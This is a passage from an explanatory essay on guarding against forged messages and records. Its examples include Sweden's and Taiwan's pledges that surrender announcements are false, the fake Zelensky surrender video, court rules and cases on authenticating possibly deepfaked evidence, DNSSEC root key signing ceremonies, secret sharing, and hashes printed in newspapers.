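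The sentence helps when an enemy captures the country's leaders. A prime minister held at gunpoint could read out a surrender, and every test of authenticity would show that the recording was genuine. The Swedish constitution also helps, because it bars the government and parliament from making decisions on occupied territory. Norway drew the same lesson from 1940, and a royal directive of 1949 told officers to treat orders to stop resisting as invalid if they came in the name of captured authorities.

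### Lost, disbelieved and imitated copies

Many households will have thrown the booklet away or lost it, but the sentence is short enough to remember, and a neighbour may still have a copy. The greater danger is that a generation never receives one. In *Information till befolkningen*, a reply to a parliamentary question, the minister for civil defence, Bohlin (2024), said that how often the government should reissue the information depended on events abroad and current needs. Someone who moved to Sweden in 2025 has received no copy by post, though a previous tenant may have left one behind.

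Disbelief is a more serious problem. A government that secretly intended to give up quickly could print the same promise, so people have to judge whether the state would keep its word, and they will look at its army, allies and politicians. Swedes appear fairly willing to resist. In the survey MSB commissioned after the 2024 mailing, 86% thought the country worth defending against a military attack and 76% said they would help in its civil defence, though people say such things more easily in peacetime.

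An enemy could also print a false booklet, such as a "revised edition" without the sentence. Large-scale forgery on paper is possible. According to Rowen, the British dropped millions of forged ration books over Germany. But millions of genuine copies of the booklet are already in people's homes, so two neighbours could compare theirs. A forger of Venezuela's tally sheets would have faced the same problem. A forger could do more in a small, isolated area where few people had kept their copies.

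### Who read the booklet, and what it cost

MSB's *Undersökning visar* (2025) reports a survey of 2,009 people on a web panel. By January 2025, 64% had taken in the booklet's contents, and 82% thought it good that households received a printed copy. About 39% had felt worried when it arrived, compared with 24% in 2018. MSB had expected this because the security situation had worsened.

The panel had too few people over 65 for MSB to report their answers separately, although older people use the internet least and probably depend most on paper. The published results also do not show how many readers remembered the sentence about resistance, the only figure that would show whether the commitment had reached people. MSB mostly asked about attitudes, general knowledge and supplies at home.

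Surveys on supplies suggest that a booklet changes what people think about more readily than what they do. After the 2018 mailing, which went to 4.8 million households, MSB (2019) found that 63% of respondents had thought more about how they would manage in a crisis, but only 22% had improved their preparations. A Gothenburg study, *Medborgarengagemang i hemberedskap i kampanj- och kristider* (2024), found that the people most engaged with such campaigns were already the best placed to cope without help. This matters less for the sentence on resistance than for food and water, because remembering a sentence takes no supplies. But the people whom campaigns reach least may also be the easiest to deceive.

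Critics say that printing a booklet for every home wastes paper when almost everybody can read it online. Finland took that view in November 2024 and published its new guide only digitally. Officials said that printing a copy for every home would cost millions and that a website would be easier to update. Norway mailed about 2.2 million paper copies that same year.

The booklet's cost and paper use are small for a national programme. At an assumed five kronor a copy for printing and delivery, Sweden's 5.2 million copies cost 26 million kronor, or about 2.5 kronor per inhabitant. If each booklet weighs 50 grams, as 32 small pages on ordinary paper would, the mailing used about 260 tonnes of paper, roughly a thin newspaper per household. Finland's argument about updating is stronger for lists of shelters and telephone numbers, which change, than for an advance commitment, where it helps that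 nobody can edit the printed copies once they are delivered.

### Taiwan's version

Taiwan faces a threat of invasion from China, and its links to the outside world are easy to cut. In February 2023 ships severed both undersea cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands, leaving some 13,000 residents with very little internet for weeks. The defence ministry had published its first civil defence handbook online in April 2022, drawing on guides from Sweden and Japan. A new edition followed in September 2025, and the government began delivering printed copies to households that November.

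The new Taiwanese handbook contains a commitment like Sweden's. It says that if China invades, people should treat as false any claim that the government has surrendered or the country has lost the war. The Swedish sentence covers any end to resistance, so read strictly it also covers a ceasefire. The Taiwanese wording is narrower, so a president who negotiated a truce without surrendering could announce it without contradicting the handbook. But a forger could exploit the same gap by faking a presidential announcement of a "ceasefire" or a "temporary order to stay in barracks".

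Neither wording is clearly better. Sweden's is a simpler rule that a frightened person can apply without thinking about definitions, while Taiwan's gives its government more freedom to negotiate but leaves a gap that an enemy could use. Taiwan's commitment also faces a sharper political dispute, because its parties disagree deeply about relations with China. Readers who distrust the governing party may see the sentence as that party's slogan, whereas Sweden has repeated its own under governments of both left and right.

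### The fake Zelensky surrender

On 2 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Ukrainian government communications centre warned on social media that Russia might be preparing a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky announcing surrender. On 16 March, a fake video appeared that showed Zelensky at a lectern telling soldiers to lay down their arms and go home to their families. Hackers also placed the false message on the website and in the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24.

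Zelensky answered the same day with a video of himself. He called the fake a childish provocation and said that the only people he would advise to lay down their arms were Russian soldiers. The channel confirmed that hackers had broken in, and Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the fake from its platforms. No Ukrainian unit is known to have stopped fighting because of it.

In the forged video, Zelensky's head did not sit properly on his body, which barely moved, and the voice was too deep. Many people had already heard a warning that such a video might come. Zelensky had also been filming himself in Kyiv since the second day of the invasion to show that he had not fled, so a sudden surrender was out of character. Because these factors coincided, nobody can say how much the warning helped. If the poor quality was decisive, the forgery's failure gives little reassurance, since anyone can now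 make a far better video in a few minutes.

The speed of the denial would also be hard to guarantee in another war, because it depended on Zelensky being alive, free and online, and on Ukrainians having a working connection. A capable forger could reply to a genuine denial with a second fake, as the British did in 1945 when they copied the German warnings.

Ukraine's warning also differed from the Swedish sentence in that it predicted what Russia would do, while the Swedish sentence promises what Sweden's own government will not do. A Ukrainian who knew that fakes were coming could still wonder whether this particular surrender was real. The warning had also gone out mainly online, not in the printed newspapers that still reach some front-line towns. If Russian troops had captured Zelensky or cut off Kyiv in those first weeks, no denial could have followed, and people would have had only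 their memory of a two-week-old post to help them judge the video.

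## Live witnesses and original documents in court

A judge can order people to appear in court, make them swear to tell the truth, and let the opposing side question them, whereas someone who hears a surrender order on the radio cannot question the speaker. The parties also have to produce the documents and recordings they rely on and show where these came from. A trial is a slow way to check a disputed claim, but lawyers used trials to challenge forged letters and altered photographs long before voice cloning existed.

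### How a recording becomes evidence

In United States federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering a recording to authenticate it with enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. The judge decides only whether the evidence meets that standard, and the jury then decides whether the recording is genuine. A judge who thinks a video has only a 40% chance of being genuine will normally still let the jury see it if reasonable jurors could disagree with her. Judges call this a low bar, and most states have similar rules.

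The usual way to authenticate a recording is to call a witness who was there and can say that it shows what happened. The witness can vouch only for the part they know about. Justia's *Iowa Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* describes a case in which a police officer's testimony was not enough to authenticate body-camera footage. The victim's testimony was enough, but only for the footage up to the moment the victim hit the ground for the second time.

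If nobody can testify to the event, a party can authenticate a recording by pointing to its distinctive details or showing that the system that made it works reliably. Authenticating text messages usually takes two steps, according to the *Authentication and Admissibility of Digital Evidence Manuscript* (2026), a guide from the University of North Carolina. A witness first confirms that the screenshot matches what was on the phone. The party then needs evidence of who wrote the message, since someone else may have been using the phone.

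Some documents, such as newspapers and public records with an official seal and signature, need no witness to authenticate them. A party who wants to prove the contents of a document or recording must also produce the original, or a duplicate if nobody has raised a genuine question about the original's authenticity. For a digital file, an accurate printout counts as an original.

### How the other side tests it

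A federal witness who lies under oath risks up to five years in prison, but cross-examination probably does more to expose a false story. The opposing lawyer can ask where the witness stood, who else was there and why the file has a later date, then compare the answers with the documents and other testimony. Judges can keep witnesses out of the room until they testify, so that they cannot adjust their stories to match. A forger therefore needs both a convincing file and a witness who can say where it came from and withstand questions about it.

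Custody records show who could have altered a recording before it reached court. A South Dakota murder case lacked good ones. After a man died in a fight at a gathering in May 2023, police got home security footage from a relative of a potential suspect instead of downloading it from the server. The footage had gaps, some longer than 22 minutes, and did not show a car running over the victim. HaystackID's *New Court Case Exemplifies Evidentiary Challenges with Deepfakes* reports that the two defendants blamed one of the victim's siblings and said an aunt had deleted footage to protect that sibling. The defendants received sentences of 22 and 27 years.

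In *United States v. Belt*, a divided Eighth Circuit panel upheld the convictions in 2026, finding that the surrounding circumstances were enough to authenticate the footage. The full court declined in July to rehear the case. A judge who wanted a rehearing objected that no witness had explained the gaps, named the software or described how the camera worked. Under a 1974 precedent, judges were to consider whether anyone had deleted parts of a recording and how its holders had preserved it. The judge argued that courts should now demand more, because people can alter videos in ways that are hard to detect. The objection is persuasive because the missing minutes covered the act that killed the victim, though nobody had alleged that AI made the footage and the gaps could have come from ordinary deletion.

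An AI-generated person cannot take an oath or answer questions. At a sentencing in Arizona, a judge allowed the victim's family to play a video in which an AI likeness of him forgave his killer. The judge knew the video was artificial but treated the forgiveness as the victim's own. An appeals court overturned the sentence on 30 September 2026, according to *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026). The court held that disclosing that the video was synthetic did not solve the problem, because the words were his sister's and the video presented them as his.

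### The fake witnesses in *Mendones*

In March 2025 the plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Judges usually decide such requests on written statements and exhibits, so the plaintiffs' witnesses might never have had to appear in court. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, submitted videos that appeared to show people testifying for them.

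Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that someone had made or altered nine of the exhibits with generative AI, partly because the plaintiffs had also submitted what looked like a real recording of a woman who appeared in two of the suspect videos. In those two, her face lacked expression and the picture looped, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* adds that Kolakowski found the speech monotone, without pauses where she expected them, and that the mouth did not match the words.

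EDRM reports that at a hearing on 12 June, one plaintiff mentioned that some of the people in the suspect exhibits were dead or that she could not contact them. Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to explain why she should not end the case. On 9 September she dismissed it with prejudice, so they cannot bring the same claims again, and in November she refused to reconsider. She could have excluded the exhibits and let the rest of the case continue. Dismissal was a much stronger deterrent, but it also ended any valid claims the plaintiffs had.

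Poor quality was the first sign that the videos were fake, and a current generator would make fewer of those mistakes. The hearing would still work against better fakes, because even a flawless video of a witness is suspicious if the witness cannot come to court and nobody can explain who filmed it.

That check works only if somebody asks for the witness. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. A grand jury, which approves federal indictments, hears only the prosecution's evidence, so no opponent was there to question the material. Prosecutors later had the charges dismissed without a public explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established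 whether the informant used AI.

### When a party calls a genuine recording fake

Courts also have to deal with the liar's dividend. In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa woman received a video of a man sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the man's hand. Police never found the device that recorded it. The defendant's lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes and argued that software could have fabricated the video, but offered no evidence that anyone had altered it.

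On 9 October 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction. According to Brown's *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (2026), the court held that the woman's detailed testimony was enough to authenticate the video, even though she was not awake during the abuse. It also held that speculation about deepfakes did not raise a genuine question about the original, so the prosecution could use a copy.

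The ruling is a sensible answer to an unsupported accusation, but recognition will become weaker evidence as fakes improve. A forger who had photographs of a room and a tattoo could reproduce both. In such a case the defence would need specific evidence, such as a conflicting timestamp or proof that the accused was elsewhere.

Lawyers have also told juries, without any basis, that evidence was fabricated. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a New York civil case, the defence lawyer said that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the defence won. The judge set the verdict aside in 2021 because nothing in the evidence supported the accusation. In 2019, an appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to stop a defendant from showing jurors how easily anyone can fake a text message, because the defendant had not connected the demonstration to the messages in his own case.

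### The proposed rule on deepfakes

The committee that drafts amendments to the federal evidence rules has worked on a deepfake rule for about three years. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the draft, Rule 901(c). A party claiming an item is an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they did, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Under that test, the judge would exclude the video in the earlier example, which had a 40% chance of being genuine.

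At the second step, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake can deceive someone who was there. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has suggested eight kinds of evidence that could support a challenge, including odd metadata, a missing original file, gaps in custody, and independent evidence that contradicts the item. Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the item. Most of the others concern its history.

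The argument for acting is that detection is unlikely to solve the courts' problem with deepfakes. At the committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, argued in 2024 that judges should decide authenticity because studies suggest jurors cannot recognise deepfakes, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. The draft would go part of the way towards her proposal, since the judge would decide only after a supported challenge.

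The argument for waiting to amend the rules is that judges have seen few disputes over deepfakes and have managed them under the existing rules. In a January 2026 survey of federal judges, only 15 of 931 respondents (1.6%) reported a challenge to a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, and most of those 15 had seen only one. But the survey had a 45% response rate, left out state courts and missed any fakes that nobody noticed. The committee decided in May that no amendment was warranted yet, but it is keeping a draft ready because amendments take years.

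The draft would not have changed the result in *Amyda*, where the defence had no evidence of fabrication. It would not have helped the defendants in *Belt* either, because it covers only generative AI and they complained about deletions. A rule that covered any serious evidence of tampering would apply to both generative AI and conventional editing, which can still easily mislead a jury.

### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

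The second proposal, Rule 707, concerns evidence that is acknowledged to come from AI, such as a facial recognition match. An expert witness who relies on software must show that the method is reliable, but a police officer who runs the software and reports the match may not have to. Rule 707 would apply the experts' standard in both cases.

The committee published a version for comment in August 2025. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association supported action, saying that prosecutors already use such evidence without experts. Others saw no problem to solve yet. The Washington Legal Foundation agreed with the aim but argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the wording would let in more unreliable evidence. Many respondents thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The revised draft uses "artificial intelligence" instead and requires advance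 notice and, normally, an expert.

The committee did not send that draft out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The amendments the judiciary published in August included neither AI rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

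Canada has moved faster by giving judges advice instead of new rules. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that the council's guidance warns judges about both fabricated evidence and false claims of fabrication. The guidance tells them to base their decisions on the rest of the evidence, not on the mere existence of deepfake technology. One of its examples is *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage was altered. The guidance isn't binding, but the council can revise it far faster than American rules can be changed.

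### Notaries in person and on video

A notary does a small part of a court's work in advance. The notary checks the signer's identity document in person, watches them sign and adds a stamp. If somebody disputes the signature years later, the notary can testify. In 2024 a company tried to foreclose on Graceland, Elvis Presley's former home, with papers that his late daughter had supposedly signed. The notary whose name and stamp were on them swore that she had never met the daughter, and a judge stopped the sale.

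French notaries have more authority than American ones. They are public officers, and a court must accept what a notary records having personally witnessed unless someone wins a special forgery action. The drawback is that a qualified lawyer must spend time on transactions that an American might complete at a bank counter in five minutes.

Most American states now let notaries notarize documents by video. The software usually examines a picture of the signer's identity document and asks questions drawn from credit or public records. An impostor who appears in person must carry a forged card, resemble its photograph and risk arrest. Over video, they can work from another country, use face-swapping software and find many of the answers in leaked data. In 2024 a Florida title company asked the supposed owner of a vacant lot to join a video call, and saw an AI-generated likeness of a woman who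 had been missing for years.

Video has one advantage because the notary normally keeps a recording that investigators can examine. Many in-person notaries keep only a line in a journal, and some states do not require even that. Appearing in person is safer for selling a house, but video may be the only practical choice for a housebound person with a routine form.

### Errors, costs and delay

People in a courtroom are not good at recognising lies. A 2006 review by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, covering more than 24,000 participants, found that people correctly judged whether someone was lying 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Cross-examination therefore works best when it brings out something others can check, rather than leaving one person's word as the only evidence. Perjury or false accusation contributed to more than half of the overturned convictions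 in the National Registry of Exonerations, an American database.

Honest witnesses also make mistakes. Eyewitnesses had identified the wrong person in roughly 70% of the first 375 American convictions that DNA testing overturned. An oath doesn't prevent these mistakes, because the witness believes what she says. In another Iowa case, according to CaseMine, a jury convicted a man largely on the testimony of two eyewitnesses after the judge excluded an expert on memory. The state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial.

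Testifying in person can be hard on the witness. In December 2025 the Iowa Supreme Court voted 4–2 to overturn a conviction because a seven-year-old had testified over one-way video instead of facing the accused. *Supreme Court grants Iowa doctor convicted of sex abuse a new trial* (Hanson, 2025) reports the majority's view that the framers of the 1857 state constitution feared false testimony from accusers who did not have to face the defendant. As a result, some children may have to testify again, or prosecutors may drop the case.

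Many people cannot afford an expert. At an assumed $400 an hour, 25 hours of a forensic examiner's time would cost $10,000, more than many small claims are worth. Federal judges can authorise payment for a poor defendant's expert in a criminal case, but people in civil disputes usually have to pay for their own. The draft deepfake rule could make this problem worse, because a challenger would have to find evidence of fabrication before the other side had to prove anything. Someone accused on the basis of a fake video might not have the original file, the device or the money to have them examined. A company with good records could authenticate its recordings far more easily than a tenant with a clip forwarded by a neighbour.

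Courts are also slow. Kolakowski took about six months to reject the *Mendones* exhibits, and the South Dakota courts and the appeals court spent more than three years on *Belt*. Their rulings bind the parties, but a false video can reach millions of people on the day it appears. Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule* reports that an AI video on social media showed Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the evidence committee, sentencing an executive to prison "for being a Republican". The court's transcript would show what he really said, but few viewers would look for it.

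The public could more easily compare a fake with official footage of the sentencing. But the federal judiciary opposes bills to allow cameras in its courtrooms, and Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras* reports that deepfakes are now among the judiciary's reasons. Footage would give forgers better material, but Furman's case shows that they can make fakes without it.

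## Public ceremonies and printed fingerprints behind digital records

Courts bring people together in person to test disputed records one at a time, and part of the internet's infrastructure also depends on people meeting in person. Four times a year, a small group gathers at one of two guarded sites in the United States to use a single cryptographic key, and computers around the world accept what that key signs. In an older method, a company publishes a hash of its customers' files in a newspaper, so that people can check the files' dates without relying on the company's word.

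### What the root key protects

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. Its top level is the root zone, a file that lists the servers responsible for each ending, such as .com or .nl. The original system could not detect forged answers, so an attacker could send people to the wrong machine by supplying a false address. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the answers.

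A resolver, the computer that looks up names for an internet provider's customers, can check these signatures from the top down. The root's keys authenticate the key of .org, which authenticates the key of example.org, which signs the address. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages the root zone and is part of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes the start of this chain, the public half of the root key signing key, which the resolver already holds.

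The root key signs only other keys. The American company Verisign holds a second key, which signs everything else in the root zone and changes every three months. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), by Verisign's Duane Wessels, explains that the root key is therefore used only when the keys change. It can stay in a safe for the rest of the year.

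The root key's importance is easy to exaggerate. A valid signature shows that the name's owner published the address, but not that the owner is honest. Most owners of .com names have never signed them, and many resolvers don't check signatures. A browser would also usually detect that it had reached the wrong machine, because that machine could not present a valid certificate for the site.

### A ceremony step by step

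The sites are in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. According to RIPE NCC (2020), the European internet registry, two designated people must open the secure room together. The room has two safes. One holds the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that contains the secret key and uses it without revealing it. The other holds small deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate the device.

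Volunteers from outside the organisation hold the metal keys to the boxes. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 of these crypto officers, seven for each site, from 13 countries including Chile, Iceland, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), at least three of a site's seven must take part, and none may have ties to ICANN or Verisign. The same document gives the PIN for every card, 11223344. The boxes and the people who hold their keys provide the protection, so a secret PIN would add little.

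The group follows a script, and witnesses initial each step and note the time. Staff start a laptop from a disc and connect it to the security module by cable. The officers insert their cards one at a time. Staff then plug in a memory stick with the keys that Verisign wants signed for the next quarter.

Someone must then confirm that the file on the stick is the one Verisign sent. The laptop computes the file's hash and shows it as 32 ordinary words, one for each byte. The hash in Wessels's example begins "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". A Verisign employee, whose identity the staff have checked, reads out the words from the company's own copy while everyone compares them with the screen. The words come alternately from two lists, so a skipped word stands out. If they match, the administrator tells the program to sign.

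The resulting nine sets of signatures overlap and together cover the quarter. Under IANA's rules, signatures are valid for at most 21 days, which limits the harm a stolen one could do. It also means the signatures expire if nobody holds the next ceremony.

The public can watch the ceremonies online. For the ceremony of 30 April 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* provides the proposed script, the copy that the witnesses annotated, footage from three cameras, the computer logs, and the laptop's operating system with its hash. Small departures from the script are common. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* (2025), a crypto officer wrote that the April 2025 ceremony was his first in two years without one.

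Witnesses can confirm that people followed the script and that the right file went into the security module. They cannot see inside the module, so they still depend on its manufacturer and the laboratories that certified it. The witnesses' independence matters most against an insider, because ICANN's staff normally cannot use the key without three outsiders in the room.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

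In 2020 this arrangement nearly failed twice because people could not get to the key. On 11 February, the day before a scheduled ceremony in El Segundo, one of the safes would not open while workers were replacing a lock. Its lock accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said the contents were not at risk and named the replica site in Virginia as a fallback.

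Kim Davies, who runs IANA, describes the repair in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*. Drilling took about 20 hours over two days, partly because it set off the lock's defences against burglars. The ceremony began four days late. No signatures lapsed, because the new ones were for the quarter starting in April.

The pandemic was a harder problem because the design relied on volunteers flying in from several continents. Domain Incite, a news site about domain names, reports that without a ceremony, signature checks would have started to fail in July 2020. The last resort in ICANN's contingency plan, which the site quotes, was to ask resolver operators everywhere to switch off checking. According to the plan, this risked widespread outages and might "fatally compromise trust in DNSSEC".

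ICANN instead asked volunteers to hand over their access. According to The Register (2020), they posted their deposit box keys in tamper-evident bags. Four volunteers did so, and different members of staff looked after their keys. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that only seven people were in the room on 23 April, while the volunteers watched and took part remotely. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, and the next one, in February 2021, also covered nine months.

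Myasoedov (2020) had objected on a mailing list that using the cards without the volunteers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. The objection was sound in principle, because while the volunteers stayed away, ICANN's staff held everything needed to use the key, and outsiders could watch but no longer block its use. Face-to-face ceremonies resumed only in 2022, according to slides from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group. Going ahead without the volunteers was still the better choice, because ICANN kept the cameras and the published script, and letting the signatures expire would have broken lookups for people whose resolvers checked them.

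Davies has since asked whether both sites should be in the United States. A third site elsewhere would make some emergencies easier to handle, but it would cost more and give attackers another target. Each site would also sit unused for longer, leaving more time for equipment to decay or for someone to tamper with it unnoticed.

### How many holders a key should need

Organisations can split a key so that several people must cooperate to use it. Adi Shamir, another co-inventor of RSA, published the standard method in 1979. If the secret is the number 5, the organisation can choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as *y* = 5 + 3*x*, and give three people the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14), one each. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off 5. One person alone can learn almost nothing, since lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.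 Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one person learns nothing at all. Using a curve with more bends raises the number of people required.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, ran its 2025 election on Helios, a system in which voters' computers encrypt the ballots and the public can check the count. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes the association's explanation that this stopped any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes or decide the outcome. One trustee, Moti Yung, then permanently lost his part, so nobody could decrypt the result, even though the encrypted ballots were intact.

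The association annulled the election in November 2025 and immediately began a new one. Yung resigned as trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that two of the three key parts will be enough in future. heise online's *WTF* says the cryptographers evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

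Requiring two of three trustees' shares instead of all three makes a lockout less likely but collusion easier. Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a share, independently of the others. If all three shares are necessary, the chance of a lockout is about 5.9%, or one in 17. If two are enough, it falls to about 0.12%, or one in 845. But if each trustee also has a 2% chance of being corrupt, requiring only two shares raises the chance that enough trustees are corrupt to cheat from one in 125,000 to one in 845.

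Adding holders can reduce both risks. IANA encrypts its backup copies of the root key with another key, which it has split among seven further volunteers. Any five of them can rebuild it. With the same 2% figures, the chance of losing too many shares is about one in 3,800, and the chance of five corrupt holders is about one in 15 million. IANA also makes each holder prove once a year that they still have their share, a check that might have revealed the IACR's problem before the vote.

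These figures assume that holders fail independently. The pandemic kept all of the volunteers at home at once, so even a threshold of one could not have been met.

### The key change of October 2026

The longer a key stays in use, the more time attackers have to steal or calculate it. ICANN first replaced the root key in October 2018, a year later than planned because of confusing data about whether resolvers were ready. It had intended to replace the key every three years, but the pandemic caused a delay, and then ICANN had to abandon a key generated in 2023 when its hardware reached the end of its life, according to the NOG.fi slides. Staff generated the current key at a ceremony in April 2024.

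Most resolvers learn of a new key automatically. ICANN published the new key in the root zone in January 2025 with a signature from the old key, and resolvers that had seen it there for 30 days began to trust it. By July 2026, ICANN reported, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted it. The figure excludes resolvers that don't report, which may include the most neglected ones. The ceremonies therefore also prepared signatures for going back to the old key.

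ICANN switched to a new key signing key (KSK) at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026 and announced four days later that the change had gone as planned. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, adds that ICANN had heard of some affected systems and was still assessing them. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

### A hash in the newspaper

The root key's signatures expire within weeks, but people may need to prove the date of a laboratory notebook or a contract decades later. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at the American telephone laboratory Bellcore, published *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. Anyone can change the date on a file, and a time-stamping service could take a bribe to backdate one, so they wanted a method that would work even if the service was dishonest. From 1995 the company Surety, which grew out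 of this work, printed a hash every week among the notices in the New York Times.

The hash covers all the documents that customers have submitted. Suppose there are only four in a week, and a toy hash function turns them into the two-digit numbers 12, 47, 85 and 31. To combine two numbers, we multiply the first by 3 and the second by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. The first pair gives 36 + 329 = 365, so 65. The second pair gives 255 + 217 = 472, so 72. Combining 65 and 72 gives 195 + 504 = 699, and the newspaper prints 99.

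The owner of the second document keeps the numbers 12 and 72 as a receipt. Years later she can hash her file to get 47, combine it with 12 to get 65, and combine that with 72 to get the printed 99. If somebody has altered the file so that its hash is 48, the same steps give 20 instead of 99. She doesn't need to see the other three documents. With a million documents, the receipt would need only twenty numbers.

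If the hash had only two digits, a forger could change commas in a false document until its hash matched the printed 47, which would take about a hundred attempts. A 256-bit hash has about 10^77 possible values, so this kind of search is hopeless. The forger could instead try to change the printed number, but that would mean finding and replacing hundreds of thousands of copies of the newspaper in libraries, on microfilm and in attics. Surety would face the same obstacle if it wanted to cheat. Georgia's election office posts a hash on social media for the same reason, but a platform can delete a post.

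### What the printed number proves

A match shows that the file existed by the day the newspaper came out and has not changed since, but it doesn't show who wrote the file, how much earlier they wrote it, or whether its contents are true.

The seal also doesn't show whether its owner sealed other files and kept them hidden. Someone could seal ten predictions, each naming a different winner of a ten-horse race, and afterwards reveal only the correct one. The valid seal would then give a false impression of foresight. To prevent this, people have to announce beforehand how many files they are sealing and what each is for.

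A printed hash shows that a photograph or recording existed by the date of printing. A video whose hash was printed in 2010 cannot have come from a generator first built in 2024, though someone may still have staged it or edited it by hand. This would answer many of the people who dismiss genuine footage as AI, but only for footage whose hash someone printed at the time, since nobody can do so retroactively.

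The method also depends on habits that few people have. The owner must keep the exact file and the receipt, and anyone who doubts the record must look up an old newspaper instead of accepting the number on a company's website. Otherwise the printed copy can only deter tampering.

### If the mathematics weakens

The safes protect the root key from theft, but anyone who could calculate the secret half of this 2,048-bit RSA key from its public half would not need to enter the room. The December 2026 findings reportedly do not make this possible, but they make replacing RSA more urgent.

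ICANN had already proposed a new signature method in February 2026. Its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarises 12 responses, including complaints that the plan did not define what would justify changing its timetable. That gap looks more serious now because the leading candidate was an elliptic-curve method, which belongs to the other family that the December findings put in doubt. Post-quantum signatures fit badly into the DNS, where operators try to keep answers below about 1,232 bytes. A single ML-DSA signature is about twice that size.

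Operators would also need a way to verify a new key, and the automatic update used in 2025 relies on the old key's signature. If attackers could forge that signature, volunteers at the ceremony could read out the new key's hash, write it down and take it home to 13 countries, where operators could compare it with what their software had received. Most operators would probably wait for a software update instead, and many of those updates are signed with the same older methods.

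Printed hashes are in a better position because they involve no secret key. They depend only on the hash function, which can fail in two ways. First, researchers may find a way to make two files with the same hash, as they did for MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017. A dishonest author can then prepare a harmless contract and a harmful one with the same hash, seal the harmless one and later produce the other. Second, researchers may find a way to make a file that matches one somebody else has already sealed. This is much harder, and nobody has a practical way to do it even for MD5. A file that its author sealed in 1995, before anybody could make two files with the same hash, therefore remains good evidence.

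Owners can also renew a seal before its hash function fails. Haber and Stornetta described the procedure in the early 1990s with the mathematician Dave Bayer. The owner hashes the file and its old receipt with a stronger function and has the new hash printed. The new seal shows that the file and receipt matched before anyone could forge the match. Hashing only the old hash would not be enough, because a forger who later found a second file with that hash could use the new seal for it.

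The same procedure can preserve old digital signatures. If a hash of a signed contract was printed while nobody could forge the signature, the contract remains good evidence after forgery becomes possible. NIST's post-quantum standards rely on modern hash functions, so the companies' assurance that the standards are unaffected suggests that those functions are sound too. An archive could combine millions of signed files into one hash and print it in a small notice. It would have to do so soon, because a hash printed after the forging method is in circulation proves little. Even if the hash is printed promptly, someone may have found the weakness earlier, kept it secret and forged a signature before the printing.

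## How the cases compare on cost, reach and failure

The same practical questions apply to cases as different as sealed ballots, a family's code word and a hash in an old newspaper. The table gives short answers for the main cases.

| Anchor | Fact it secures | Who must act beforehand | How soon people know | Who holds it | How it fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
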